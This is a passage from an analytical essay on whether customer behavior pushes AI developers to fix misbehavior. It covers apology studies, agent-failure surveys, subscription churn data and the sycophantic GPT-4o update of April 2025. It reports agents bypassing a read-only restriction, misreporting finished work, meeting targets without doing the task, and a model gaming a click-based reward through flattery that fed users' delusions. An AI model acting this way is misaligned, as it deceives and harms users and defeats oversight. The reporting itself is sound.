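Every participant saw an apology and a successful correction, and Alice was always satisfied. The experiment therefore shows which apology people like, but not whether apologizing keeps customers.

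*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated from their ChatGPT histories, dating from December 2022 to January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of a student returning the following week, ahead of every kind of completed task. Students who kept revising their prompts or expressed frustration were more likely to stop using ChatGPT. Ammari and colleagues conclude that people find it rewarding to see a breakdown acknowledged and repaired, which they call "repair gratification."

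Prior commitment to the tool may also explain why students came back after an apology. Chatbots often apologize because a user has objected, and a student who bothers to object may already be committed. Commitment can't be the full explanation, because revising a prompt also takes commitment, and it predicted leaving. Still, with 36 students and no random assignment, the study cannot establish that the apologies brought students back.

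It also found, worryingly, that engagement suffered at least as much when ChatGPT declined a task by stating its limitations as when it made an outright error. A chatbot that admits it can't do something is behaving well, but on this evidence its developer would lose no more customers by letting it try, fail and apologize.

Users cannot take a chatbot's apology as a sign that it has corrected anything. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged answers from 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The models apologized in 33% of replies, and in 59% of those they left the original claim unchanged. That 59% isn't a rate of false apologies, because a model is right to keep its claim when the user is mistaken.

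Developers can also improve the wording with little effort. Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written instructions for recovering from errors, and the average score for its recoveries rose from 48.9% to 76.7%. AI models scored the recoveries, so the result is weak evidence of how customers would react.

### Which failures put people off AI agents

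Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied which failures make people less willing to delegate work to AI agents. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, first went through 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described a failure by an agent. They sorted the failures into 23 types in seven groups:

- misreporting what the agent did, or what files and tools it had;
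- overstepping its authority;
- social faults, such as flattery and overconfidence;
- meeting a target without doing the task;
- departing from instructions or an agreed plan;
- wasting time and money, or stopping too early;
- exposing private information.

They left out simple inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, so the list is close to a catalog of misbehavior.

In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users of agents each read about five of the failure types, with a realistic example of each. For each type, they reported whether they had encountered it themselves, then rated how serious it was and how likely they would be to delegate in future. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type.

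| Failure | Raters who had met it | Share of failures reported on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 15 of 17 | 1.4% |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 13 of 16 | 1.3% |
| Overconfidence | 13 of 17 | 3.6% |
| Running on without making progress | 11 of 17 | 15.4% |
| Bypassing security controls | 5 of 17 | 1.3% |
| Meeting a target without doing the task | 4 of 17 | 1.9% |
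| Exposing private information | 1 of 14 | 2.5% |

Bypassing security controls was the only failure that clearly reduced people's willingness to delegate compared with the others. In one example, a user told an agent that a folder was read-only, and the agent gave itself permission to write there. Willingness to delegate after this kind of failure averaged 2.14 on a five-point scale, about 0.9 points below the rest. Flattery, ignored instructions and false reports of finished work did not stand out as reasons to stop delegating. People rated exposing private information almost as serious as bypassing security, but the researchers reported no similar drop in willingness to delegate. Each type of failure had so few ratings that the researchers could easily have missed moderate effects.

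People who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Mittal and colleagues compare this to other research on risk, in which people give more weight to a danger they read about than to the same danger learned from experience. Users who had experienced a failure had also found workarounds. One discarded an agent's changes, redid the fix by hand and began checking every edit, yet called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. But the study recruited frequent users, so, like the Google interviews, it missed people who had quit. The ratings also measure intentions, which people may not act on.

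The study also shows that developers may learn little from complaints. Before reading the examples, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure. Nobody mentioned flattery, though 13 of 16 later recognized it from their own experience. The types of failure that people complained about most on Reddit were not the ones that most participants had experienced. A developer that relied on such posts would hear a lot about agents that kept running pointlessly and little about agents that agreed with users who were wrong.

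### How cheap repair reduces the return on prevention

The subscriber in the earlier example is worth about $136 to the company. If a certain failure would drive away one in every hundred subscribers who meet it, each failure costs the company $1.36 on average. If an apology costs almost nothing and keeps three quarters of the people who would have left, that average falls to about 34 cents.

More generally, let V be the value of a subscriber, q the chance that a failure drives them away, r the share of would-be leavers that an apology keeps, and a the cost of the apology. A failure then costs the company

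q(1 − r)V + a,

which is also the most it would pay to prevent one. If a is close to zero, the return on prevention shrinks toward nothing as r approaches 1.

Suppose a failure wastes $1 worth of the user's time and costs 80 cents to prevent. Prevention is worth more than it costs, and a company that couldn't apologize would pay for it to avoid losing $1.36. If the company can apologize, prevention saves it only 34 cents, so it lets the failure happen and apologizes. Compensation works the same way but with a larger a, as when Anthropic reset usage limits after problems with its coding assistant in spring 2026.

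This is not always bad for users. If the apology comes with a quick correction that cuts the user's loss to 20 cents, spending 80 cents on prevention would be wasteful. It harms users when the apology keeps them as customers without undoing their loss, for example when an agent has deleted an afternoon's work or a chatbot apologizes and then repeats a false claim.

### Whether repeated failures wear out forgiveness

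People might forgive a failure once or twice and then lose patience. Suppose a subscriber meets the fault ten times. Ignoring the few subscribers who would already have left, the ten failures cost the company about $13.60 if it never apologizes and about $3.40 if apologies keep working. If apologies work only for the first two, the failures cost about $11.56, so the company would keep most of its incentive to prevent the fault.

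In a University of Michigan study, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologized, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that people lose more trust in a robot when it breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler response. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people became less willing to give a robot another task after as few as two errors.

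People who lose trust in an AI system don't necessarily stop using it, though. Lionel Robert, one of the Michigan researchers, said people might work around the robot instead, and chatbot users do the same.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used bets to measure how repeated errors affect trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result. Some groups saw a run of high-confidence wrong answers early on.

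| Confident errors early in the game | Average bet on the last 20 questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents |

In an experiment with a simulated AI, a single confident error had no significant effect on participants' bets. Three or more errors reduced bets, which stayed low even after dozens of answers with accurate confidence levels. This suggests that users' tolerance has limits. But nine errors reduced bets no more than five did, and people still bet more than half the maximum. If customers behave like this, a developer loses something from the first few failures and almost nothing from later ones, so the worst systems would face the least pressure to improve. However, the experiment cannot show when repeated failures would make people leave, because the AI never apologized and participants could not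 switch to another one.

Trust can also recover when a system visibly improves. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which people who were shown that a robot had improved trusted it more than they had at the start. It also cites a study in which people considered agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none. AI developers release new models often, and each release may give disappointed users a reason to try again. That rewards developers for fixing faults, but also makes it less risky to release a system first and fix it later.

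## What card payments show about who cancels

Card payments record actual departures, whereas the studies so far mostly cover people who stayed or experiments in which nobody could leave. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used American credit and debit card records to study who pays for AI, how long they keep paying and when they switch. Most subscribers leave a provider within a year, so they clearly aren't locked in. It is much harder to tell whether they leave because of misbehavior.

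### How many subscribers leave

The records cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. Egan and colleagues looked for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, reports that the main analysis uses only months when a person made at least 20 card transactions, so that the card studied was probably the person's main one. That leaves 82 million consumers.

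In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four providers' services; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) also found that roughly 3% of Bank of America households paid for AI. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people, and those earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely as those earning under $50,000. Nearly all subscribers had basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

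Annual retention ranged from 20% to 45% across the providers, lower than for many other subscription products. 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives a figure for each company. The last column below shows the constant monthly churn that would produce each figure.

| Service | Still paying after a year | Equivalent monthly churn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 45% | 6.4% |
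| xAI | 33% | 8.8% |
| Anthropic | 30% | 9.5% |
| Google | 25% | 10.9% |
| Netflix and Spotify | nearly 70% | about 3% |

The lowest AI figure here is 25%, while the paper's own range starts at 20%, so the breakdown is approximate.

Actual churn is much higher in the first month than later. According to 凤凰网, 77% of new OpenAI subscribers were still paying after one month. About two fifths of those who left within the year had left by then, and about 5% of the remaining subscribers left each month after that. Some of the early leavers may have been disappointed, but others may have needed a chatbot for a single project.

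### How easily one service replaces another

Some people pay for more than one service. Michigan Public (2026) describes Kirby Plessas, who spends a total of $40 a month on ChatGPT and Gemini and expects to add Claude. Customers may buy a second subscription because the two services work well together, or just because they are very keen on AI. Egan and colleagues built a demand model to separate these explanations.

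In the model, people choose whichever combination of subscriptions is worth most to them after paying for it, including none at all. The value of a service depends on how much they like AI in general, how much they like that provider, the quality of its models and the price. With two services, A and B, the idea can be written as

value of both = value of A + value of B + Γ,

where Γ is the extra value, positive or negative, of having the two together. If Γ is positive, each service makes the other more useful. If it is negative, they are substitutes, and the second adds less for someone who already has the first.

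Suppose ChatGPT is worth $12 a month more than its price to someone, Claude is worth $8 more than its price, and Γ is −$14. Having both is worth $6 more than their combined price, so this person pays for ChatGPT alone. A better Claude model then makes Claude worth $15 more than its price. Having both is now worth $13 more than their combined price, which is less than Claude alone, so the person drops ChatGPT and pays for Claude. If Γ were −$2, they would have paid for both all along, and OpenAI would not have lost a subscriber when the new model came out.

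Following the same people over time helps show whether they pay for more than one AI service because they like AI in general or because they benefit from combining the services. For example, someone who pays for ChatGPT in some months and Claude in others, but rarely for both at once, probably likes AI and sees the two as substitutes.

Egan and colleagues found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but have much weaker preferences between providers. People who value OpenAI's products tend to value Anthropic's too. As the companies' models have become more capable and more alike, consumers have increasingly treated them as substitutes, and paying for several at once has become less common.

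Subscribers are also very sensitive to price. 凤凰网 reports an estimated price elasticity of demand of about −4.6, which implies that between a third and a half of paying users would leave if the price rose 10%.

### Why subscribers are not captive

Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major releases. In the month that OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to that company or resubscribed rose by about 25%, according to 凤凰网, and the effect was nearly as large the next month. If switching costs, one of the six possible reasons for putting up with misbehavior, held most customers in place, few would leave each year and a rival's new model would make little difference.

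Market shares can also change quickly. University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge* reports on a study of British bank and card payments. Between December 2025 and July 2026, ChatGPT's share of consumer spending on AI subscriptions fell from 74% to 53%, while Claude's rose from 7% to 29%. This is only limited evidence of switching, because new customers and more expensive Claude plans could explain much of the change. The number of subscribers was roughly doubling each year. If spending grew at the same pace, the market expanded by about half in those seven months, and spending on ChatGPT rose slightly even as its share fell.

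The American retention figures are stronger evidence, because they cover people who had already subscribed. A developer can't assume saved conversations and habit will keep a customer who wants to leave. But some people find it hard to leave, and others may switch only because the rival offers something much better.

### Why departures do not show that users punish misbehavior

Card records show that someone canceled, but not whether the reason was an invented citation, a finished thesis or a better coding assistant. Misbehavior costs a developer money only if it drives away people who would otherwise have stayed. A company could lose 70% of its subscribers every year without any of them leaving because of dishonest answers.

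Switching rises around new model releases, which suggests that greater capability draws many people away. This is uncertain, because a new model may also invent fewer facts or follow instructions better. The researchers discuss "quality" in the study's model mostly in terms of what AI models can do, and it is not the same as behavioral quality. A developer could respond to customers who leave for greater capability by building a more powerful model that misbehaves just as often.

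High churn can weaken a company's incentive to fix a fault. By the churn formula, a fault that adds 0.1 percentage points to monthly churn costs a company with 20% annual retention about a quarter as much per subscriber as it costs one with 45% retention.

Competition on price has a similar effect. By a standard rule in economics, a firm that maximizes its current profit earns a margin equal to its price divided by the size of its price elasticity of demand. If each provider faces an elasticity of −4.6, its margin on a $20 plan is about $4.35, less than half the $10 assumed in the earlier example. AI developers may accept even smaller margins while they pursue growth. When services are close substitutes, customers can leave more easily, but the developer loses less profit when one does.

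On the other hand, a company with high churn has to keep winning new subscribers, so it has reason to protect its reputation. This gives it the most reason to fix faults that people can see or read about before they sign up.

The study also leaves out free users and business contracts. Card payments don't show when free users leave, and these users may be the least willing to put up with a chatbot's errors. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, so most of Anthropic's revenue is outside the data.

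### How subscriptions can last longer while churn stays high

Research by the American bank PNC seems to contradict these findings. PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (April 2026) says that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier." The average number of consecutive months that households had been paying rose from 4.9 to 6.7 over about two years. The February edition had put the average at 7.5 months, and PNC does not explain the difference. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* presented the April result under the heading "Not a lot of churn."

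PNC measured how long subscribers had been paying on average, not churn or retention, which is the share of people still paying after a set period. In a fast-growing market, the average is low because so many subscribers are new, and it rises when growth slows, even if people cancel at the same rate.

Suppose the number of new subscribers grows by a share g each month, and a constant share c of all subscribers cancel. Once this has gone on for long enough, the average time that current subscribers have been paying is

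(1 + g) ÷ (g + c) months.

CBS News reports that the share of households paying for AI grew by about 155% in a year, or roughly 8% a month. The table shows the average at that rate and at a slower rate of 5% a month.

| Annual retention | Average at 8% monthly growth | Average at 5% monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 40% | 7.0 months | 8.5 months |
| 45% | 7.5 months | 9.2 months |

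PNC's averages of 6.7 and 7.5 months are therefore compatible with a market in which most people leave within a year, although the calculation is simplified because churn is higher in the first month. PNC noted that growth had slowed from its peak, which alone would raise the average. Retention may also have improved, but the bank's figures cannot show whether it did.

The studies may also treat switching differently. Someone who replaces ChatGPT with Claude has left OpenAI, but their household is still paying for AI. PNC doesn't say whether changing providers ends a run of consecutive months. If switching doesn't end the run, people could be increasingly likely to keep paying for AI while still switching companies readily, as Egan and colleagues' model would predict.

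Retention figures are also higher for established subscribers than for new ones. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were already paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had not also been paying for Claude were still subscribed. In the card study, the rate at which OpenAI lost subscribers after their first month implies about 75% retention over six months. That is close to YipitData's figure, which would be too high if YipitData missed some cancellations.

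Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* is harder to reconcile. It found that 74% of ChatGPT customers were still paying after three quarters. At a steady cancellation rate, about 67% would still be paying after a year. The company may have studied a different period or counted customers more generously.

### Forgotten subscriptions

Some people keep paying only because they haven't gotten around to canceling. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav et al., 2025) measures how common this is by looking at what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card. Subscriptions normally renew automatically, but a customer with a new card usually has to enter new payment details, and so has to decide whether the service is still worth having.

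The researchers studied ten American subscription services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, using card data from 2017 to 2021. They compared customers whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. For all ten services, cancellations jumped in the month the card was replaced. If everyone had been reviewing their subscriptions every month, a new card should have made little difference.

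Einav and colleagues then estimated how much longer people kept paying as a result. In one version of their model, customers often forget to consider canceling. They make an active decision in only 18% of ordinary months on average, which raises the companies' revenue by 87%. In the other version, customers pay attention but find canceling a nuisance, which raises revenue by 120%. The researchers could not separate the two explanations with their data, though they think inattention matters more.

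The card data are older than ChatGPT, and people who use a chatbot every day are less likely to forget that they are paying for it. The 23% of new OpenAI subscribers who left in the first month had clearly not forgotten their subscriptions. Einav and colleagues also found that most of the services they studied lost unusually many subscribers after the first month, and they left that month out of their analysis. Subscribers who stay but gradually stop using the product are more likely to be inattentive. Some of the 45% of OpenAI customers still subscribed after a year may be in this group, so even that figure could overstate how many are satisfied.

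Inattention also hides the effect of a fault. Suppose a fault makes 1,000 subscribers want to cancel, and each has an 18% chance of acting on it in any month. About 180 would cancel in the first month, 450 within three months and 700 within six. A one-month A/B test would detect less than a fifth of the eventual losses. By the time most of these people cancel, the company may have released another model, and nobody could connect the cancellations to the fault from the payment data.

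In Einav and colleagues' models, a rule requiring companies to ask customers to renew every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue that comes from inertia. Such a rule would also make retention a better guide to what customers think.

### What people say about choosing and leaving assistants

Surveys can cover motives, which card data cannot record. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports on 388 survey responses collected in late 2025, mainly from technology communities on Reddit and professional networks. When asked about the most frustrating limitation of chatbots, 170 people gave answers that the researchers sorted into themes.

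| Frustration | Answers out of 170 |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | 38 |
| Refusals and content filters | 26 |
| Losing track of earlier context | 17 |
| Usage limits | 15 |
| Slow responses | 14 |
| Ignored instructions | 13 |
| Sycophancy | 5 |

These users mentioned invented facts most often, so they do notice some misbehavior. Few mentioned sycophancy. It may rarely bother them, or they may not think of it until someone shows them an example, as in the earlier study of AI agents.

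The order changed when survey respondents named what they most wanted from their preferred assistant. Image and video generation led with 25 of 159 answers, followed by long-term memory with 19 and better factual accuracy with 14. People who complain about invented facts may still choose a product for its new features.

The survey doesn't show whether frustrated users leave. Respondents were asked which assistant they had switched from, but not why. Complaints about invented facts were most common for ChatGPT and Gemini, yet ChatGPT's average satisfaction was 3.78 out of 5, almost the same as Claude's 3.80. Daily ChatGPT users rated it 3.89, while less frequent users rated it 3.28. This may be because unhappy users cut back without quitting, or because people are less happy with a product they have not learned to use well.

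Trying a rival before ChatGPT may make people less forgiving of its faults. Users whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while the 39 who had started with another rated it 2.82. The second group might have been harder to please from the beginning, but they also had another chatbot to compare it with. Users who have known only one chatbot may assume that its faults are normal.

More than 80% of the respondents used at least two assistants. Some may use a second as a workaround, to check or replace the first, and others may use each for what it does best. Using several could also be a step toward leaving one. Claude users who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude. In the YipitData panel, 72.5% of ChatGPT subscribers who also paid for Claude kept ChatGPT for six months, about eight percentage points lower than the rate for those who didn't pay for Claude.

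Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed a broader group of 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of people overall and for 33% of coding tasks, which suggests that people often choose an assistant for what it does well.

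Trust was less closely linked to market share. Among people who ranked both companies' assistants for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users. Companionship was the only task for which distrust was the leading reason people avoided AI. For finding information, coding and work, the leading reason was cost.

Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, more than half the price of a typical $20 subscription. People may overstate what they would pay, and the experiment did not cover invented facts or flattery. But the result suggests that customers will pay for a quality they can't observe in use if the seller describes it clearly and they believe the seller. A developer that wanted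 to charge more for honest answers would need a measure of honesty that buyers could understand and trust.

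## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the backlash against its replacement

Few people in the surveys named sycophancy as a problem, but in April 2025 ChatGPT users complained about it so loudly that OpenAI withdrew an update within days. The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The case shows in unusual detail how customers influence a developer, because OpenAI later explained how it had trained and tested the model, and employees told reporters more. Usage figures had favored the flattering version before the complaints. A few months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, but users complained about that too, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back.

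### How thumbs-up clicks entered training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. Engineers first train a base model to imitate ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like it.

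The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A founder asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

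honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w passes one third. The main signal still favors honesty, but the user signal outweighs it. Two changes that each added 0.2 to w would look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would make the model flatter users. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with the update, which also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

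In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) points out that thumbs-up clicks are unusual training data. Standard methods compare two answers to the same prompt, whereas a thumbs-up judges one answer alone, and Lambert wonders who regularly clicks it. He infers that OpenAI trained a second model to predict the clicks, and that GPT-4o then learned to get high scores from that model without giving better answers. He also cites the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT users do both, often when asking about their own ideas.

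OpenAI also showed ChatGPT users pairs of slightly different answers, millions of times, and trained GPT-4o on their choices, according to Wall Street Journal reporting republished by To Vima. Early versions trained heavily on such data barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to another Journal article summarized by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Yet the shift to user feedback greatly increased the number of daily users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). In the card data, people seemed to switch mostly for more capable models, but here they used a product more because of how it behaved, and part of the behavior they liked was a fault.

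### What the A/B test measured

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had built many versions of the April update, picked the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on a small number of users. One version, which employees called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

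OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These tests were a poor check on HH because engineers had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, and measuring whether users are pleased does not show what the model did to please them.

A/B tests transmit market pressure much faster than cancellations do. If people return more often to one version, managers can expect more of them to keep paying, and can choose that version before anyone has left. This works well when a fault annoys people enough to make them use the product less. If they enjoy the fault, d in the churn formula is negative, and the test pushes the company toward the fault. OpenAI could therefore have released a flattering chatbot without anyone there wanting one, simply by picking the candidate with the best test results.

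Lambert thinks the flattery came from a training and evaluation error, though some of his colleagues in AI thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only when people objected. He says the people who train behavior at the leading developers weren't thinking about retention. He may be right about them, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

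A small test is also much better at detecting a popular change than a rare harm. Suppose 100,000 people try each version, and half of those with the old one return on a given day. If the new version raises this to 51%, the difference is more than four times the typical chance variation, too large to put down to chance. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in each group. If the new version raised that number by a tenth, the difference would be seven people, which chance alone could easily produce. OpenAI also could not have seen this increase because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

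OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what staff call a "vibe check" and said it felt off. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

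OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI did test for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a bad result would not normally stop a launch. Managers therefore had to weigh the testers' impressions, or "vibe checks", against good scores on everything the company measured. They launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision OpenAI later described as wrong. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

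### Four days of complaints

OpenAI finished releasing HH, an update to GPT-4o, on Friday, April 25, and chief executive Sam Altman announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Others on X and Reddit competed to bait it into ridiculous praise. The flattery also broke a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, noted by Fortune, that the assistant should help users rather than flatter them.

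By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Cancellations are very unlikely to have forced this decision, because subscribers who cancel have usually paid until the end of the month, so OpenAI's revenue would barely have changed by Sunday. The complaints worked because they were public, specific and embarrassing, and because OpenAI could fix the problem quickly by restoring an older model.

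Test users had liked the model that the public hated, perhaps because the people who post about ChatGPT have different tastes from the average user. Another likely reason is that test users saw only their own conversations. A person whose idea ChatGPT calls brilliant may well believe it. Once people began posting their conversations, they could see that it was calling everyone's ideas brilliant, including deliberately bad ones. Praise from a chatbot is close to a credence good, which is a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, but comparing answers in public let users judge the praise.

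The rollback removed only the most obvious flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that employees called GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI accepted its milder sycophancy because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

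### Users who kept coming back

Through that spring and summer, ChatGPT encouraged some people's delusions. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

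HH was in general use for only about four days, so it can't account for most of this harm. It is hard to say how much GPT-4o as a whole is to blame. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled 300 cases of delusion, most of which involve that model. But GPT-4o was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, so it would feature in most cases even if it were no worse than other models.

These users did not put pressure on OpenAI the way customers of a faulty product normally would. Many used ChatGPT for hours every day, so on a chart of daily users they looked like satisfied customers. The first warning came in March, in emails of praise to Altman and other leaders from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

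A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) points to the same problem with measuring success by use. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but a company that measures success by use would still count these users as its best customers.

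The findings also cast doubt on OpenAI's first remedy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with praise that people tire of, but it would do less for someone who has believed a delusion for months and is grateful to the chatbot for it.

### GPT-5 and the demand for the old model

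On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back on delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

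Keeman and Keeman (2026) report more mixed results in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They sent the same scripted messages, in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, to GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the new generation. An AI judge scored 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Empathy | Detecting a crisis | Avoiding unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.73 | 8.41 | 9.70 |
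| o4-mini | 8.80 | 8.93 | 9.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.83 | 9.20 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could have been due to chance. The newer models recognized danger more reliably but were more willing to give advice better left to a professional. In a scenario about a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The test did not score flattery, so it can't rule out that people who called GPT-5 cold missed being agreed with. An AI judge may also miss differences in warmth that a lonely person would feel.

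Many users called GPT-5 cold and were angry that they could no longer choose the old model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after each major release. After GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative ones rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study. Capability alone cannot explain this, because Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing and thought it seemed to invent facts less often.

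Some users wanted GPT-4o back for reasons other than flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One person who ran a creative business called the model's sudden removal "a huge blow." Lai argues that taking away users' choice of model turned individual complaints into a collective protest about their rights.

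These posts came from just 381 accounts. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company later said some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. Public complaint had again changed OpenAI's decision quickly, but this time the company brought back a model it considered less safe.

A paying user who loves GPT-4o and cannot get it elsewhere has a strong reason to protest and can credibly threaten to cancel. People harmed by the model, or their families, are less likely to form an organized group of subscribers. From complaints, which Hirschman called "voice," a company learns what its vocal customers want, and they may not want a better-behaved model.

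### Code Orange and the use of user signals

OpenAI soon had a commercial reason to make its newer models warmer too. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange," telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Also in October, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

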